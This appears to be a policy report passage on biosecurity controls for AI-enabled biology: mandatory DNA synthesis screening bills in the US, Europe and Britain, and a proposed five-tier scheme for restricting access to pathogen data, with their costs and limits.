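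FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists both heads of AI companies and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA as signatories. The DNA company leaders' support is more telling, because they know what screening involves and would have to obey the law, while the AI company heads are asking for rules on a different industry. The DNA companies also have a commercial reason to want the law, since those that already screen compete with others that save money by not doing so. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks of legislation.

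Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would write the rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

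### Europe, Britain and the rest of the world

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on orders of risky synthetic DNA and on the customers who place them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it before it can become law. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance, which the government published in October 2024.

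American rules may affect companies abroad before their own governments act. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that making screening a condition of access to the US market could spread it around the world, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep American customers. This seems likely for large exporters, but the rules would have less effect on companies that sell only in their home countries.

Screening coverage is hard to measure. IBBIS keeps a map of DNA suppliers, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. A count of companies is also a poor measure of the share of orders screened, because it weights tiny and very large suppliers equally. The paper also finds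 that many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the subject, which is more encouraging than if they actively opposed it.

Cost is another reason for the differences. A government that requires its own companies to screen orders may put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated software that could remove much of this expense. The software also keeps orders private, which matters to drug companies with valuable designs. The paper suggests that once screening is free, countries that have signed the Biological Weapons Convention may be obliged to require it.

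Even when the screening software is free, someone has to investigate flagged orders, contact customers and keep records for years, and a small company may have nobody to spare. False alarms can also delay customers' experiments. The system's developers expect progress in protein design to make it gradually less effective, though they think it may prevent widespread access to the most dangerous pathogens for many years.

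In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate scientists to get. Its remaining target is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that criminals shouldn't be able to work out from public information which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with publishing test results. Publishing each company's scores would put pressure on the worst performers, but would also identify them to criminals, so regulators may have to see more than the public does.

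Sentinel Bio supports screening DNA orders, but Monrad and colleagues there say that AI and other technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy. They say that screening may one day be less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority. The organisation has started a second programme on other physical steps, such as the experiments that contract laboratories do for customers.

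### Five levels of pathogen data

Controls on data would apply much earlier, before anyone trains a model. The developers of Evo 2 left some viruses out of its training data, but other people can add such data back to an open model, and each developer decides alone what to exclude. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the most worrying data before it becomes generally available to AI developers. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering had endorsed controls of this general kind.

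Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use. The proposal rests on evidence that training on viral data makes models better at virus-related tasks. Like Evo 2, the protein-design model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data.

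| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | As above, plus proof of identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
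| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | As above, plus approval of the intended use and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | As above, plus screening before access and closer tracking of users and data |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system would be new and would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from removing the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, because the weights could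 contain much of what the model had learned from that data.

The rules would cover only newly created data, because nobody can recall the large amount of data that scientists around the world have already copied. Controlling new data could still matter because producing it takes money and expertise, while computing power and coding skill are becoming more accessible. The data of most concern links a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour, and scientists have to do experiments to get it.

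Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using objective criteria such as virus family and the amount of data, and a committee would review their decision by a fixed deadline. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies without federal grants. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in charge permanently, because it funds much of the research it would be judging. But if Congress is slow, they think the NIH should start with its own rules.

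### Open science and outbreaks

Restricting access to data could slow research on vaccines and treatments. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, so they leave most biological data unrestricted. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, takes a similar view in Owens (2026), *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Guerra favours large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the small part most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so restrictions would mainly affect universities and research institutes.

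Scientists have good reason to worry about how such a system would work in practice. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals would help, but they would require enough qualified reviewers, and the proposal includes no estimate of how many.

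Small laboratories might struggle to pay for secure computing. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees to help cover its running costs. Scientists in poorer countries would need affordable access too, or the system would repeat the inequality in access to GPT-Rosalind.

Delays during an outbreak could lead to more deaths, because laboratories need to compare new samples quickly to see how a virus is changing and whether tests and vaccines still work. The proposal would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This addresses most of the concern about delay, but in the first days of an outbreak nobody yet knows whether it is significant. Vaccine researchers also do much of their work before an outbreak starts. The exemption would have to take effect quickly, and approved scientists would need routine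 access between outbreaks.

The scientific basis is also uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to a task to do it well, but they note that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread. If models can learn the same things from ordinary data, the levels would restrict the wrong data. Researchers could test this by training models with and without particular kinds of data, and it would be sensible to run more of these tests before writing detailed rules. Countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data published in one country is available everywhere.

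### How far these controls make up for open models

Screening DNA orders and limiting access to pathogen data help against different people. Limits on new data would do little to stop a novice who uses an open general model to try to make a known pathogen, because information about known pathogens is already public. But a DNA maker that screens well would probably recognise the novice's order, since screening software detects known sequences best.

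Screening works less well against a skilled team trying to design something new, because the sequence may not resemble anything on a list. Data controls are more useful here. The team could retrain an open genome model, but it would have to produce for itself the experimental results needed to make the model good at the task. A government with its own laboratories might manage that and could also make its own DNA, so neither control would do much to stop it.

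Good data controls could make open release safer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers have less reason to keep a model's weights private if the data needed to retrain it for harm is hard to get. University scientists could then keep downloading and adapting models such as Evo 2, and only the few who needed the restricted data would have to apply for it. This benefit would come slowly, because the rules don't cover existing data and the most useful results for some viruses may already be public.

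Neither control is strong enough to justify ignoring what a model can do. Screening depends on thousands of correct decisions by companies in many countries, and the data rules are still only proposals. The RAND report recommends nine kinds of protection that reinforce one another. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) likewise treats synthesis screening and data governance as parts of prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it and responding. Once an open model has been released, though, screening DNA orders is probably the most useful single measure, because it still works when nobody can withdraw the copies.

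Neither control reduces cyber misuse. An attacker with a working program can copy it at almost no cost and doesn't need a company to manufacture it, so there is no order to check. Restricting data wouldn't work well either, since attacking and repairing software require much the same knowledge and most of the material is already public.
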